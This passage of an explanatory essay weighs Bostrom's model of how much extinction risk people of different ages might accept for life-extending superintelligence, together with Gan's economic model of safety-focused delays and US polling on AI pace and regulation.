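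Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. For anyone who cares about future generations, the 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

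Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and was never meant as an acceptable level of risk. It leaves out much else that matters, including how the years of life are shared among people. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. A lottery would also give people equal chances but extremely unequal results. These are reasonable clarifications of the model, and they confirm that nobody should read its percentages as advice.

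Readers have also doubted the 1,400-year lives. A launch could go well, with AI doing nothing terrible, and still not bring a cure for ageing that everyone could get. Bostrom considers his figure conservative because superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections too. But on the simple model, even a small chance of such long lives can make a large risk acceptable. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of bringing them and otherwise added nothing, a 20-year-old could still accept a risk of up to 69%, and a 75-year-old up to 92%. If that chance were 1%, the limits would be 18% and 54%, so the young and old disagree more when the benefit seems less likely.

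The simple model also treats death as the worst outcome. Anyone who thinks a failed launch could well lead to a permanent dictatorship rather than death should accept much less risk than the table suggests, especially if they are young.

### What a delay might buy

These calculations do not determine how much safer AI would become during a delay. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled this. In the model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and making it safer. Its safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later system.

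The example begins when AI can fully automate programming. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to reach AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% risk of irreversibly losing control along the way. Gan then considers a regulator that allows a delay of at most a year, because a rival could catch up, and limits the risk to about 1.6% per company per month.

The company could meet both limits by spending the first year entirely on safety research and then developing AI along the original path, a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the company needs only an eighth of it for development instead of half, and puts the rest into safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 2% under Gan's central assumption about the productivity of safety research, and still falls to 8% if that research is about a third less productive.

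Customers would get nothing for 30 months. Full service would resume once development is complete, so over five years they would lose about 13% of the value of the company's services. If the regulator could rely on the central assumption, a plan with a smaller loss for customers would meet both limits. The company would spend seven and a half months on safety alone and then keep serving some customers, who would lose about 4% of the five-year value. The risk would again be 8%.

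On these figures, young and old people would both gain from a delay. An 80-year-old's chance of living to see a safe outcome would rise from 25% at full speed to about 87% with the first plan's one-year delay, and a 20-year-old's would rise from 25% to about 92%. Their interests differ only when a year's delay reduces the risk slightly, by less than about four percentage points in the earlier example with a starting risk of 20%.

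The risks in Gan's model are assumed. The 18 months, the 75% and the maximum delay of a year all come from one group, AI Futures, which said it was highly uncertain and gave the risk figures "for the sake of example". The group also supposed that good regulation could cut the risk to about 40%. Gan treated that cut as the effect of a year's pause and calculated that, to achieve it, each month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger, a rate nobody has measured.

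If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan's central case assumes, no plan could keep both the risk and the delay within the regulator's limits. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk, because people would spend longer alongside dangerous systems. In the example, reserving most computing power for customers and safety research would then raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, and making companies use only older models for their research would raise it by about 17.

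Gan's results on timing partly support Bostrom's preference for a late pause. If safety knowledge stays useful as AI advances, a one-year pause works best at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete and research becomes three times as productive, the best pause starts about nine months in and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. So waiting for better systems to study helps only slightly, even when the assumptions favour it.

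For a young person deciding whether to support slower development, how productive safety research is matters more than exactly how many years they have left. A year's delay adds almost nothing to a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death, but they would still wait longer for useful products, and they could face more danger if safety research was failing.

### What people of different ages say they want

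Bostrom's model implies that older people should be more eager for superintelligence than younger people. American polls do find younger people more worried about AI, but none of the questions was about how long to wait for AI that could extend people's lives.

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that people under 30 expressed more concern about the pace than people aged 60 or over, but didn't give the size of the gap. They quoted a 62-year-old who worried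 that AI could make people lazy but said "the speed doesn't really bother me".

The Pew Research Center asks more broadly whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned, more excited, or both equally. In June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Most of that increase happened between 2022 and 2023, and the figure has barely moved since, but *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) found that young adults' concern was still rising. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reported that young adults were also the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

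Young people's reasons for wanting slower AI development may have little to do with superintelligence. In November 2025 the Harvard Youth Poll surveyed 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29, and 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Someone with that worry might want offices to adopt AI more slowly and have no opinion about the risk of extinction. The poll included no one over 29, so it can't show whether young people worry more about work than older people do.

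Many people also doubt the medical benefits on which Bostrom's argument depends. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults. In it, 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice as many as were comfortable. Respondents were split on whether AI would improve patients' health, and young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022. People who doubt that AI will help doctors much have little reason to take a large risk in the hope of living for 1,400 years.

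Support for regulation varies less by age than the model might suggest. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) put support for more regulation at 66%, with 12% wanting less. Majorities of every generation, and of Democrats, independents and Republicans, wanted more regulation. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but the result fits with other surveys.

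Two-thirds of Americans supporting "more regulation" doesn't show that they want a slowdown, because the phrase can mean anything from labels on fake videos to a ban. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit, asked 3,128 adults more directly, by having them choose between rules and speed. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted faster development even if that meant fewer rules. Most people therefore seem willing to accept some delay for the sake of safety, but Gallup didn't specify how long the delay would be.

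Differences between what people say and what Bostrom's model implies don't prove either wrong. Bostrom notes that people may disagree about how dangerous AI is, care about their families or future generations, or misjudge their own interests. A 75-year-old who wants AI to slow down may be thinking of a grandchild, or may not believe that superintelligence would make anyone young again.

### Rules that cause little or no delay

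The conflict Bostrom describes between young and old is about when to launch superintelligence. Disclosure rules and most other proposed regulation would hardly change the launch date, so people of every age can support them without deciding how long they would wait for a cure for ageing.

Requiring approval before release could cause a short delay. If the risk of catastrophe were 20%, a month of testing would need to reduce that risk by about a third of a percentage point to benefit an 80-year-old. For a 20-year-old, almost any reduction would be enough. A month of testing that found serious dangers and led companies to fix them would therefore benefit both. If the tests found nothing useful, the older person would lose more by waiting.

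Only pacing and bans are meant to delay advanced AI by years, and their effects on young people would depend on when the delay came and how researchers used it. Bostrom's calculations assign a value to the years people lose by waiting, but they can't show whether a particular law would make AI safer.
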